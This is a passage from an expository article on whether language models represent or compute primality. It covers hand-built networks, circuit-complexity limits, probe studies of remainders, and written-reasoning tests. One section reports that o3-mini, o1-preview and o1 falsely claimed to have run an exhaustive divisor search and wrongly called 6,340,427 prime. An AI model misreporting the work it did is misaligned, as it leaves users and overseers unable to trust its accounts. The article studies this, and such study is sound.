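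A test of that size can easily miss a fault in the units for the largest primes. Only two composites in the range have 313 as their smallest prime factor, 97,969 (313 × 313) and 99,221 (313 × 317), so a network without the unit for 313 would get only those two wrong. A uniform random sample of 2,000 numbers would miss both about 96% of the time. The arithmetic behind the formula is better evidence that the network is correct than the test score is, and anyone with the code could check all 99,998 inputs.

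New sessions of Claude rebuilt the network twice from the description, and both versions again scored 100%. A session that received only the task also built a network that scored 100%. Claude can evidently write a program for trial division as a set of weights, but that doesn't mean its own forward passes contain such a program.

### Unusual parts

Language models don't normally use a cosine as the activation function in their MLP units. The usual activation functions bend once or twice and don't repeat, so a single unit cannot pick out the multiples of 7. The hand-built network also omits layer normalization, the step that rescales hidden states in standard transformers.

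Its 64-bit arithmetic is also unusual. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that skips some whole numbers above 256. Even 32-bit arithmetic would be risky. Near 100,000, neighbouring 32-bit values are 0.0078 apart, and an error of one such step in n would shift n/2 by 0.0039. The unit for 2 outputs 0 whenever n/2 is more than about 0.002 from a whole number, so the network could fail to detect that an even number is divisible by 2.

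A transformer could also find the remainders with more ordinary units, but it would need more of them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a transformer can add a series of numbers modulo m using ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The width of its MLPs is roughly four times the sum of the prime powers in m's factorization. If the numbers added are the digits multiplied by their place values, and m is the product of the 65 primes, the construction needs three layers with about 37,000 units each. This is enough to find the remainders, but a smaller network might also work.

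### How the network grows with the numbers

The method needs one unit for every prime up to the square root of the largest number it has to handle. The table compares that count with the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024 that has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP units each.

| Numbers up to | Largest prime needed | Units | Layers needed at 14,336 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,999 | 313 | 65 | 1 |
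| a million | 997 | 168 | 1 |
| a billion | 31,607 | 3,401 | 1 |
| a trillion | 999,983 | 78,498 | 6 |
| 10^18 | 999,999,937 | 50,847,534 | 3,547 |

By this count, a language model could have enough units to handle numbers up to a trillion, though it also needs them for everything else it does. Even Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the same family, has only about 6.7 million MLP units across its 126 layers, far too few for numbers up to 10^18.

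The precision has to grow as well. With the published factor of 10,000, the cosine formula separates multiples from near misses only for primes up to 443. Larger primes need a larger factor, and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can probably support this for n up to a trillion if each prime gets its own factor. It fails near n = 10^18 for two reasons. Neighbouring 64-bit values are 128 apart there, so a prime and the composites next to it round to the same value. And for primes near a billion, the cosine of a near miss differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10^−17, so it rounds to 1. A network for such numbers would have to work with pieces of n, as the digit tests do.

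### Faster tests need more steps in a row

Trial division scales badly as numbers get longer. The lecture slides *primes in p* note that it takes about √n steps for a number n that is only about log n digits long. Each extra digit therefore multiplies the range of possible divisors by about 3.2.

Much faster tests exist. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published the AKS test, the first that always gives the right answer in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Tests of this kind use an identity that *Deterministic Polynomial-Time Primality Testing with a Single Binomial Congruence* (2026), which presents a newer one, writes as

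(1 + X)^n = 1 + X^n.

The identity holds for every prime n if multiples of n count as zero. For n = 5, the middle coefficients of the expansion are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all multiples of 5. For n = 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, but the 6 is not a multiple of 4. Writing out all the coefficients would take about n steps, so the tests check the identity in a smaller system where high powers of X reduce to lower ones.

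An older test by Miller is easier to compare with the hand-built network. It raises small numbers, called bases, to powers related to n − 1 and checks the remainders modulo n. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) gives a version that tries every base up to 2(ln n)² and is correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the form that matters here, in November 2026, so Miller's test no longer depends on an unproved assumption. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that computer checks found no errors.

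Near a trillion, Miller's test needs at most about 1,500 bases, while trial division needs 78,498 primes. Near 10^18, Miller's test needs about 3,400 bases, while trial division needs 51 million primes. A network could test all the bases side by side, and it would be much narrower than one that does trial division. But it would also have to be deeper, because each base takes a chain of squarings. To find 2^14 modulo 15, for example, a computer squares 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, and squares 1 to get 1. It then multiplies the results for 2^2, 2^4 and 2^8 to get 4. If 15 were prime, the result would be 1, so 15 is composite. The same procedure takes about 40 squarings near a trillion and 60 near 10^18, and each squaring needs the result of the one before.

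### What a fixed number of layers allows

Complexity theorists study this trade-off with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. AC0[p] adds gates that check whether the number of 1s among their inputs is a multiple of a prime p.

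Primality is outside all of these classes. Allender, Saks and Shparlinski showed in *A lower bound for primality* that an AC0 circuit with primality tests as extra components could compute *majority*, which is whether more than half of its inputs are 1. Earlier work had proved that AC0[p] circuits cannot compute majority, so they cannot test primality either. Similar results hold for recognising square-free numbers and computing greatest common divisors. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) still called this the best lower bound for primality from circuit complexity.

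Transformers can take majorities by averaging over tokens, so the result doesn't limit them. They are limited to a larger class, TC⁰, which allows majority gates. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided its internal precision grows only logarithmically with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to much higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

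Whether primality is in TC0 still appears to be an open question. ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), the listing of an online research archive, has nothing from mid-September to 21 November that settles it. A proof that primality is outside TC0 seems a long way off, because researchers have few ways to prove that any problem is. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems that its maintainer last checked in August 2026, treats it as unknown whether TC0 differs from NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

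All these results apply as numbers get longer without limit. They don't rule out a correct test for numbers up to a fixed length, since a constant-depth network with enough units can divide by every prime it needs. The hand-built method would need only 34 units for the numbers in Zhang and colleagues' test of GPT-4.

### Extra tokens and written steps

Filler tokens carry no information, but they can help a transformer by giving it more places to compute in parallel. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that with enough of them, transformers of constant depth can solve every problem in TC0. If primality is in TC0, then some transformer with filler tokens can test numbers of any length.

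Writing out intermediate steps also adds depth to the computation. When a model writes down the result of one squaring, the next forward pass can start from it, so a chain of 40 squarings doesn't have to fit into a single pass. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length, a transformer can in principle carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, including AKS, though how accurately real models do this has to be tested.

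### Training may not find the same solution

The hand-built network shows only that a transformer can represent trial division for numbers of modest size. Its cosine units would be hard to learn through training. For numbers near 100,000, the unit for 7 works only if its weight equals 1/7 to within about one part in six million. With a random weight, a unit would output 0 for more than 99% of numbers, and those examples would give ordinary training no signal for adjusting the weight.

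Mehta and colleagues also report hand-built transformers that find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two three-digit numbers with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with the difference between the two. These transformers scored 100% on the tests, whereas Charton's standard base-10 model, whose weights were trained, learned only 13 of the first 100 GCDs. The comparison is loose, because Charton's numbers could have six or more digits and his models had far fewer layers than the hand-built version that repeats one small block 1,000 times.

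Pretrained language models contain some periodic features for numbers, so the hand-built design is at least a useful guide to what researchers could look for inside them.

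## Which remainders pretrained models encode

Like the hand-built network, pretrained language models represent numbers partly as waves, but most of these waves have the wrong periods for finding primes. A wave that repeats every 7 integers picks out the multiples of 7. Researchers have most consistently found waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 integers, so their values depend only on a number's last two digits.

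In the most detailed study, Fu and colleagues could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from all the large pretrained models they tested, but remainders modulo 7 from only one. They didn't probe for primality itself, and nobody else appears to have published such a probe of a pretrained language model, so the remainders are the closest evidence there is.

### Approximate size and exact digits

Knowing roughly how large a number is doesn't help much in deciding whether it is prime. About 2,500 integers lie within 1% of 123,457, for example, and about 210 of them are prime. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of three models to predict the logarithms of numbers with 2 to 10 digits. The predictions followed the true values closely, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the right number.

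Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar limit, with a typical error of 2.3% in their best case. They also asked seven open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, and two of them nearly always named the second number, which resembles GPT-4's default answers about primes. A linear probe on the seven models' hidden states was right more than 90% of the time. A wrong answer about 123,487 therefore doesn't prove that a model's hidden states lack the information.

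Individual digits are much easier to recover exactly. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes that map each digit to a point on a circle, with 9 next to 0. They used numbers up to 2,000 and held out 200 of them for testing. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from the third onwards.

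Probes for the digits in base 7 got only 8% and 5% of the numbers right. The last digit in base 7 is the remainder modulo 7, so the low accuracy is a first hint that the remainder is hard to read. It isn't conclusive, because the test counted a number as wrong if any of its digits was wrong.

Levy and Geva also checked whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the hidden state to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should change that digit by 5. The answer changed exactly as intended, for example from 375 to 325, in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of the answers were close to the intended one. A random number would match the intended answer 0.1% of the time, so the model does use the circles, though probably alongside other codes.

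The codes aren't just copies of the written digits. Levy and Geva applied the same probes, which had been fitted only to numerals, to the words "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, the probes gave the right number 68.6% of the time.

### Waves used for addition

Much of the evidence that models use waves comes from addition. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. Some parts of the model narrowed down the approximate size of the answer, while others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, including the correct answer, 108. The most prominent short-period waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

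When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from random weights, it was less accurate and developed only the low-frequency waves that track a number's size. Its accuracy rose to 100% when they gave it the pretrained embeddings at the start. Pretraining on text had evidently already put useful information about remainders into the embeddings.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined sums of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the hidden state for a number a with just nine quantities: a itself, and

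cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call this shape a helix because it combines a straight line with circles. To test it, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the hidden state for that number with the nine-quantity description of the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the right number's real hidden state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

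The helix worked less well for other tasks. For dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, compressing the hidden state to the same size with a general-purpose method preserved more of the information GPT-J needed than the helix did. The models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

The four periods all divide 100, so adding 100 to a number leaves every wave unchanged. But it changes the remainder modulo 7 by 2. The waves alone therefore cannot pick out multiples of 7, and the straight-line part would have to be very precise to make up for that.

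More elaborate probes show that models often encode a number's exact value. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built a probe from sine and cosine waves with many periods and applied it to six models reading ordinary text. It identified single-token numbers held out of its training with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. The exact value determines the remainder modulo 7, but the model may not have computed that remainder. A linear probe for n mod 7 tests whether the remainder is already available in a simple form.

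### A spike doesn't guarantee a readable remainder

To look for waves, Fu and colleagues calculated the *Fourier spectrum* of the number embeddings. If e(n) is the embedding of n, the strength of a wave with period T comes from the sum

F(T) = (1/√1000) × Σ e(n) × (cos(2πn/T) − i sin(2πn/T)),

taken over n from 0 to 999. The sum is large when the embeddings rise and fall in step every T integers. A *spike* is a period where the squared length of F is clearly higher than at neighbouring periods.

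Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system tested, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models that aren't transformers, and older word vectors such as GloVe. They appeared even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

The mod-T probe, a more demanding test, is a linear classifier with T possible answers, fitted to nine tenths of the numbers and tested on the rest. Testing on held-out numbers is essential because the embeddings in the models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves have 1,024 dimensions, so a linear probe could probably fit even arbitrary labels for 900 numbers.

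They prove a theorem about the relation between spikes and probes, for periods that divide the number of integers. It has two parts:

- If the spectrum has no power at period T or at the shorter periods that fit into it a whole number of times, a linear probe cannot do better than guessing.
- The power can be as large as you like and a linear probe may still do almost no better than guessing.

The first part holds because the groups of numbers with different remainders then have the same average embedding, which leaves the usual fitting method, logistic regression, nothing to work with. (Another linear rule could still beat guessing, since groups with equal averages can differ in other ways.)

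The proof of the second part gives each number a single coordinate, A × (n mod T) + B × (n div T), where n div T is n divided by T, rounded down. With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 9.5, the number 457 has the coordinate 7 + 9.5 × 45 = 434.5. The numbers stay in their usual order, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, and will classify at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers correctly. Scaling up A and B by the same factor increases the power but doesn't change the order.

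Noise can have the same effect. Suppose one coordinate is a tenth of a standard deviation above average for even numbers and a tenth below for odd ones. Over 1,000 numbers, this difference adds up to a spike about eleven times as high as the background. But a probe, which has to classify each number separately, would be right only 54% of the time, a kappa of 8%.

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of language model, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes stayed at chance for every modulus. The transformer's kappas were 96% for mod 2 and 85% for mod 10. In the LSTM, the representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the probes couldn't tell the digits apart. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing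 it, raised the LSTM's kappas to 85% for mod 2 and 39% for mod 10.

A linear probe can also underestimate what a model has stored. The transformer's kappa was 85.4% for mod 10 but 63.5% for mod 5. A number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5, so converting the mod-10 probe's answers would have given a kappa of at least 84%. The mod-5 probe may have done worse because digits such as 2 and 7, which leave the same remainder modulo 5, lie on opposite sides of the digit circle, so a linear rule can't easily group them. A low score for mod 7 is therefore evidence against a simple code, but it doesn't rule out a more complex one.

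### Numbers from 0 to 999

Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on the embeddings of eight pretrained models. The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent for the numbers that each model's tokenizer treats as single tokens. These include all or nearly all of the numbers from 0 to 999 in most models, but only 877 of them in Mamba-2.8B and 819 in the two GPT-2 models.

| Model | Parameters | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
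|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 100.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 48.5 | 100.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
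| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

Probes recover the remainders that depend only on the last digit almost perfectly in every model. For mod 3, the other half of the digit rule, probe accuracy ranges from chance in the GPT-2 models to nearly perfect in three of the others. For mod 7, it is at or near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where the probe was right about 87% of the time (a kappa of 84.4%).

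Several scores are slightly below zero, so the probe did worse than guessing. This may be because numbers with similar embeddings often differ by 1, 10 or 100. None of those differences is a multiple of 3, 7 or 9, so a probe that relied on similar numbers would tend to choose the wrong remainder.

Larger models seem to do better, but the eight models also differ in design and training data, so these results can't establish that size is the cause. Within the Llama 3 models, the kappa for mod 3 rises with size from 34% to 74% to 99.8%, while the kappa for mod 7 doesn't improve. Mamba-2.8B encodes mod 3 much better than Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is more than twice as large.

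For primality, knowing a number's remainders modulo 2, 3 and 5 is equivalent to having the digit rule. The remainder modulo 7 would be the first to add information beyond that rule. Of the 100 composites below 1,000 that pass the rule, 37 are multiples of 7. The other 63, such as 121 and 143, have a smallest prime factor of 11 or more. Fu and colleagues tested no modulus above 10 on these embeddings.

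DeepSeek-V3's score doesn't show that it divides by 7, either, because an embedding is a stored vector that the model looks up when it reads the token. Training must have somehow grouped the multiples of 7, perhaps through multiplication tables and worked exercises. The probe wasn't trained on the test numbers, but the model had almost certainly seen all of them many times.

### Numbers up to a million

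Longer numbers are a better test because the model has to combine several tokens. For numbers up to 999,999, Fu and colleagues probed the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer of seven of the models. The kappas are again in percent.

| Modulus | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Mamba-2.8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
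| 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 88.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 92.7 |

Accuracy for remainders modulo 7 was at chance in all seven models. The study doesn't report results for remainders modulo 3 on these numbers, and it leaves out DeepSeek-V3, the only model whose embeddings had a readable remainder modulo 7.

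For 123,487, this means a linear probe could detect that the number ends in 487 but not that it is divisible by 7. The last three digits don't help distinguish it from the prime 123,457, because primes are spread almost evenly among the endings that aren't multiples of 2 or 5. A primality probe limited to the remainders readable in this table would do no better than the last-digit test, which scores 50% on a digit-matched set. Knowing the remainder mod 7 exactly would raise that to only about 60%.

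The high scores for the other moduli may involve little computation. If the numbers were drawn uniformly, 90% of them had six digits. Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer splits a six-digit number into two three-digit tokens, and the second token is the number's remainder modulo 1,000. If the other Llama 3 models split numbers the same way, their kappas of 88% to 92% for mod 1,000 could come almost entirely from the last token.

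Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiments showed that untrained networks would be a useful comparison here. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) makes the same point about image models. In a simulation, a linear probe recovered two underlying quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide. A successful probe for mod 10 is therefore weak evidence about what a model learned. The failure on mod 7 is harder to explain away, because the probe failed even though random features can help probes succeed.

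The failure is also limited evidence, because the probe was linear and covered only one middle layer, and the published description doesn't mention any prompts that asked about divisibility. A model might compute a remainder modulo 7 only when a prompt requires it, and perhaps in a later layer.

### Combining three-digit tokens

A model that reads three digits per token could test whether a six-digit number is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 by subtracting the first token, a, from the second, b. This works because 1,000 is one less than 7 × 11 × 13, so 1,000a + b leaves the same remainder as b − a for each of these divisors. Therefore, 7 divides the number exactly when a and b leave the same remainder modulo 7, and the same is true for 11 and 13. The table shows this calculation for the example numbers.

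| | mod 7 | mod 11 | mod 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, 123 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Second token, 487 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 123,487 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second token, 457 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 123,457 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Longer numbers work the same way if the blocks start from the right, with the signs alternating.

To use this test, a model would need embeddings that contain each token's remainder and a step that compares the remainders. In seven of the eight models, the linear probes found no usable remainder modulo 7 in the embeddings. In DeepSeek-V3, the probe recovered the remainder for most tokens. If it is right about 87% of the time for each token, and its errors are independent, it would get both remainders right for about 75% of six-digit numbers.

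A model that encodes the remainders of two numbers may not combine them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition and probed its hidden states just before the answer to a + b. A linear probe read the last digit of a correctly 87.0% of the time and that of b 98.1% of the time, but that of the sum only 12.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Extra training aimed at numbers made the sum much easier to read. Kantamneni and Tegmark did find waves for the sum in three larger models, so a pretrained model can combine remainders.

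The test fails for numbers whose length isn't a multiple of three when the digits are grouped from the left. For example, 17,087 is 7 × 2,441. Grouped from the right, it becomes 17 and 087, and 87 − 17 = 70 is a multiple of 7. Grouped from the left, it becomes 170 and 87, and 87 − 170 = −83 isn't a multiple of 7, so a model applying the six-digit test would miss the factor. The correct calculation is 2 × 170 + 87 = 427, or 7 × 61, because the first token stands for hundreds and 100 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With eight digits, the multipliers become 5, 2 and 1. A model would need a different rule for each length up to six digits or so, and could select the right one only at the last token.

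A model can find a number's remainder mod 3 by adding up its tokens' remainders, however the tokenizer groups the digits, because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Llama-3-8B's embeddings contain nearly all the information it needs to do this.

### Where the readable remainders come from

Fu and colleagues changed the training text of their small transformer to find out which parts of it produce the readable remainders. Some changes limited how many numbers the model could see together, and others cut the text into short windows. In the *swap* condition, they replaced runs of numbers with runs from other documents, which preserved typical sequences of numbers but separated them from the surrounding words. In the *resampling* condition, they replaced each number with one drawn at random from the same overall frequencies.

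| Change to the training | Kappa for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| One number at a time | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8% |
| Resampled numbers | about 0% |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, including the resampling. The readable remainders evidently came from both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Even with only one number visible at a time, the kappa for mod 2 was 85.9%. Switching from one common optimizer to another, with the training text unchanged, lowered the transformer's kappa for mod 10 from 85.4% to 72.1%.

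This is the same kind of learning as in the integer sequences, where numbers that appeared in similar contexts acquired similar vectors. In English text, numbers with the same last digit share many contexts. For example, prices often end in 9 and estimates in 0. Multiples of 7 such as 119, 126 and 133 share far fewer, apart from an occasional count of days in weeks. Results for mod 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in all of these runs, although the results for Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 show that models trained differently can encode some of these remainders.

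Training on arithmetic can also lead models to encode remainders that probes can read. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, with three digits per token. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry, and the models learned to encode remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000, almost perfectly. When every number and every sum was a single token, the probes stayed near chance. No sum in that task exceeds 999, so nothing favours arithmetic modulo 1,000 over modulo 1,111. By the same reasoning, three-digit addition that wraps around at 1,001 might encourage models to encode remainders mod 7, since 7 divides 1,001, but ordinary decimal addition doesn't.

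The base changes which remainders appear, as it did for Charton's models of common divisors. In six-digit addition, Fu and colleagues got these results:

- In base 10, probes read mod 2, 5 and 10 perfectly.
- In base 15, they read mod 3, 5 and 15 perfectly.
- In base 16, they stayed at chance for every modulus.

The base-16 result is surprising, because the last digit in base 16 shows whether a number is even. Fu and colleagues argue that 10 and 15 each split into two factors that share no divisor other than 1, which lets a model break the problem into smaller ones, while 16, a power of 2, can't be split this way. That may be right, but one base is weak evidence for it. Charton's model in base 625, a power of 5, learned to recognise powers of 5 within five epochs, though on a different task. Runs in bases 9 and 14 would help settle the question, and base 14 should also produce a readable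 remainder modulo 7.

### Divisibility in multiplication and common-divisor problems

Models may encode more about divisibility when a problem makes it relevant. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues (2025) probed models on expressions such as a × b. They found substantial information about the divisibility of a and b, but the representations tended to be local and not robust. The result bears on primality only to the extent that it covers divisors other than 2 and 5. When the operands are small, a model could also have memorized which ones are divisible by a given number. Only 14 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 7, so a model could memorize each one without learning a method that would extend to 123,487.

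Videla's *How Would You Do Math If You Only Had Matrices?* describes a project on arithmetic inside a Llama model. In problems about greatest common divisors, certain directions in the hidden states separated multiples of 2, 3 or 4 from other numbers. Suppressing some of these directions changed the model's behaviour on the task, which is a stronger test than reading them with a probe. The essay gives no figures for these results. Videla also warns that several probes seemed to recognise the operation in a problem, such as multiplication, until a change of wording showed that they had learned the phrasing. Fu and colleagues could also read remainders from Llama-3-8B's embeddings, almost perfectly modulo 2 and 3 and with a kappa of 82% modulo 4.

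### Features labelled "prime"

Researchers also look for concepts without choosing them in advance, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model then usually writes a short label for each feature. Some of these labels mention prime numbers, so readers could easily think that someone has found a representation of primality.

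There is little evidence for the labels. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, labels one from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B "prime numbers greater than 1". This feature most strongly promotes forms of "prime" in the output, followed by "composite" and "itself". These words fit a definition of primes, such as "a number divisible only by 1 and itself", so the feature may respond to text about primes rather than to prime integers.

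A feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B has an even more promising label, "whether a given number is a prime number". But the output tokens Neuronpedia lists for it include a semicolon, "es" and "ni", and none has an obvious connection with primes. Neuronpedia shows no examples of text that activates either this feature or the one in Llama. Other labels refer to the word itself. Neuronpedia describes a feature in the small model Pythia-70M as the term "prime" and one in GPT-2 Small as mentions of the word "Prime".

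Researchers could easily check whether a feature represents primality or just the topic of primes by putting 123,457, which is prime, and 123,487, which is not, into the same sentences, some about primes and some about other things, such as invoice numbers. A feature for prime integers should be active for 123,457 in both kinds of sentence and inactive for 123,487. A feature for the topic should be active for both numbers in the sentences about primes and for neither in the others. The test would need many such pairs, matched for digits, because a feature that responds to famous numbers could pass with a single pair.

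## Primality questions answered with written reasoning

Linear probes failed to read remainders modulo 7 from the hidden states of seven pretrained models. A model like Llama-3-8B could still find that 7 divides 123,487 by writing out the division. Most tests that ask chat models about primality allow written steps, and some allow code, so their scores measure what a model can work out. That may be far more than the model encodes when it first reads the number.

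### Long division, one digit at a time

The number 123,487 passes the digit rule, so it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. To test 7, a model can use long division. At each step, it writes the next digit after the previous remainder, divides by 7 and keeps the new remainder. The table shows the steps for both example numbers.

| Step | 123,487: divide by 7 | Remainder | 123,457: divide by 7 | Remainder |
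|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 53 | 4 | 53 | 4 |
| 4 | 44 | 2 | 44 | 2 |
| 5 | 28 | 0 | 25 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 5 |

No step involves a number above 69, because the previous remainder is at most 6 and the new digit at most 9. A model that can divide each number from 0 to 69 by 7 and copy digits can therefore divide a number of any length by 7. Showing that 123,487 is composite requires testing only four primes as divisors, but showing that 123,457 is prime requires testing 70, the largest of which is 349. Those 70 tests take about 400 steps like those in the table.

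A correct answer reached through written division is no evidence that the hidden state at the end of "123,487" contained the number's primality, or even its remainder modulo 7. That hidden state only had to contain the digits or let the model look them up again. Once the model has written "remainder 0", later hidden states can contain the result because it is already in the text. To study the initial representation, researchers have to record hidden states before the first written step.

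With code, the model has even less to do, since it only has to copy the number into a line of Python. OpenAI built o3 and o4-mini to run Python while they reason, according to the models' system card, so a user who sees only the final answer may not know whether the model used code. Telling a model not to use code doesn't always work. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, gave three reasoning models that instruction for a number puzzle in June 2025. The instruction was enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, but the researchers had to switch off ChatGPT's coding tool.

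### Claimed steps that the model skipped

Written reasoning can also skip the division. In an undated post, Halstead and Westover describe a test of o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. They gave the model a short program that tries every divisor from 2 upwards and told it to carry out the program exactly as written on 6,340,427, which is 1,861 × 3,407. Almost every time, the model found no factors and called the number prime.

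One version of the prompt included a comment that falsely described the number as prime. Removing the comment did not significantly change the answers, but it made claims of an exhaustive search much less common in o3-mini's responses. Halstead and Westover also tested five versions of the prompt on two older models, o1-preview and o1, with about 150 runs per model. They counted false claims of having followed the procedure in 61 of o1-preview's responses and 123 of o1's.

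The number 6,340,427 passes the digit rule and its smallest prime factor is 1,861, so a few quick checks would suggest that it is prime. Calling it prime is the error we would expect from partial computation. GPT-4 made the opposite error in the 2023 snowballing cases, where it invented factors for primes. In both cases, researchers could learn how the model reached its answer only by checking the arithmetic it wrote down, and a model's own description of its method can't replace that check.

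### Mersenne primes and their lookalikes

Rahman first described his main test in *Large Language Models in Numberland*. He ran it from 30 December 2024 to early January 2025 on OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5, Microsoft Copilot and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. He calls the last model Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic didn't release that version until February 2025. He used the companies' chat apps, invited the models to show their reasoning, and averaged the results of three runs. The prompts didn't forbid code.

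One part of the test asked whether each of 25 numbers was prime:

- Eleven had one to seven digits, and all but 361 (19 × 19) were prime.
- Four were primes with 17, 28, 36 and 54 digits.
- Ten had the form 2^p − 1, of which five were Mersenne primes and five were composite "lookalikes".

Because 19 of the 25 numbers are prime, a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 76%. The o1 model did best, and the other four scored about the same as one another. Gemini, Claude and Copilot scored only slightly higher than they had on a set of advanced calculations (between 53% and 64%), so they may have done no better than they would have by always answering "prime".

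The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. Rahman and Mishra found that the most common mistakes were on large primes. For Mersenne primes, size made no difference, but the models often misidentified composite numbers of the same form as prime. The table lists the ten numbers of this form and how many primes a model would have to try in trial division to determine whether each is prime.

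| Number | Value | Smallest prime factor | Primes to try |
|---|---|---|---|
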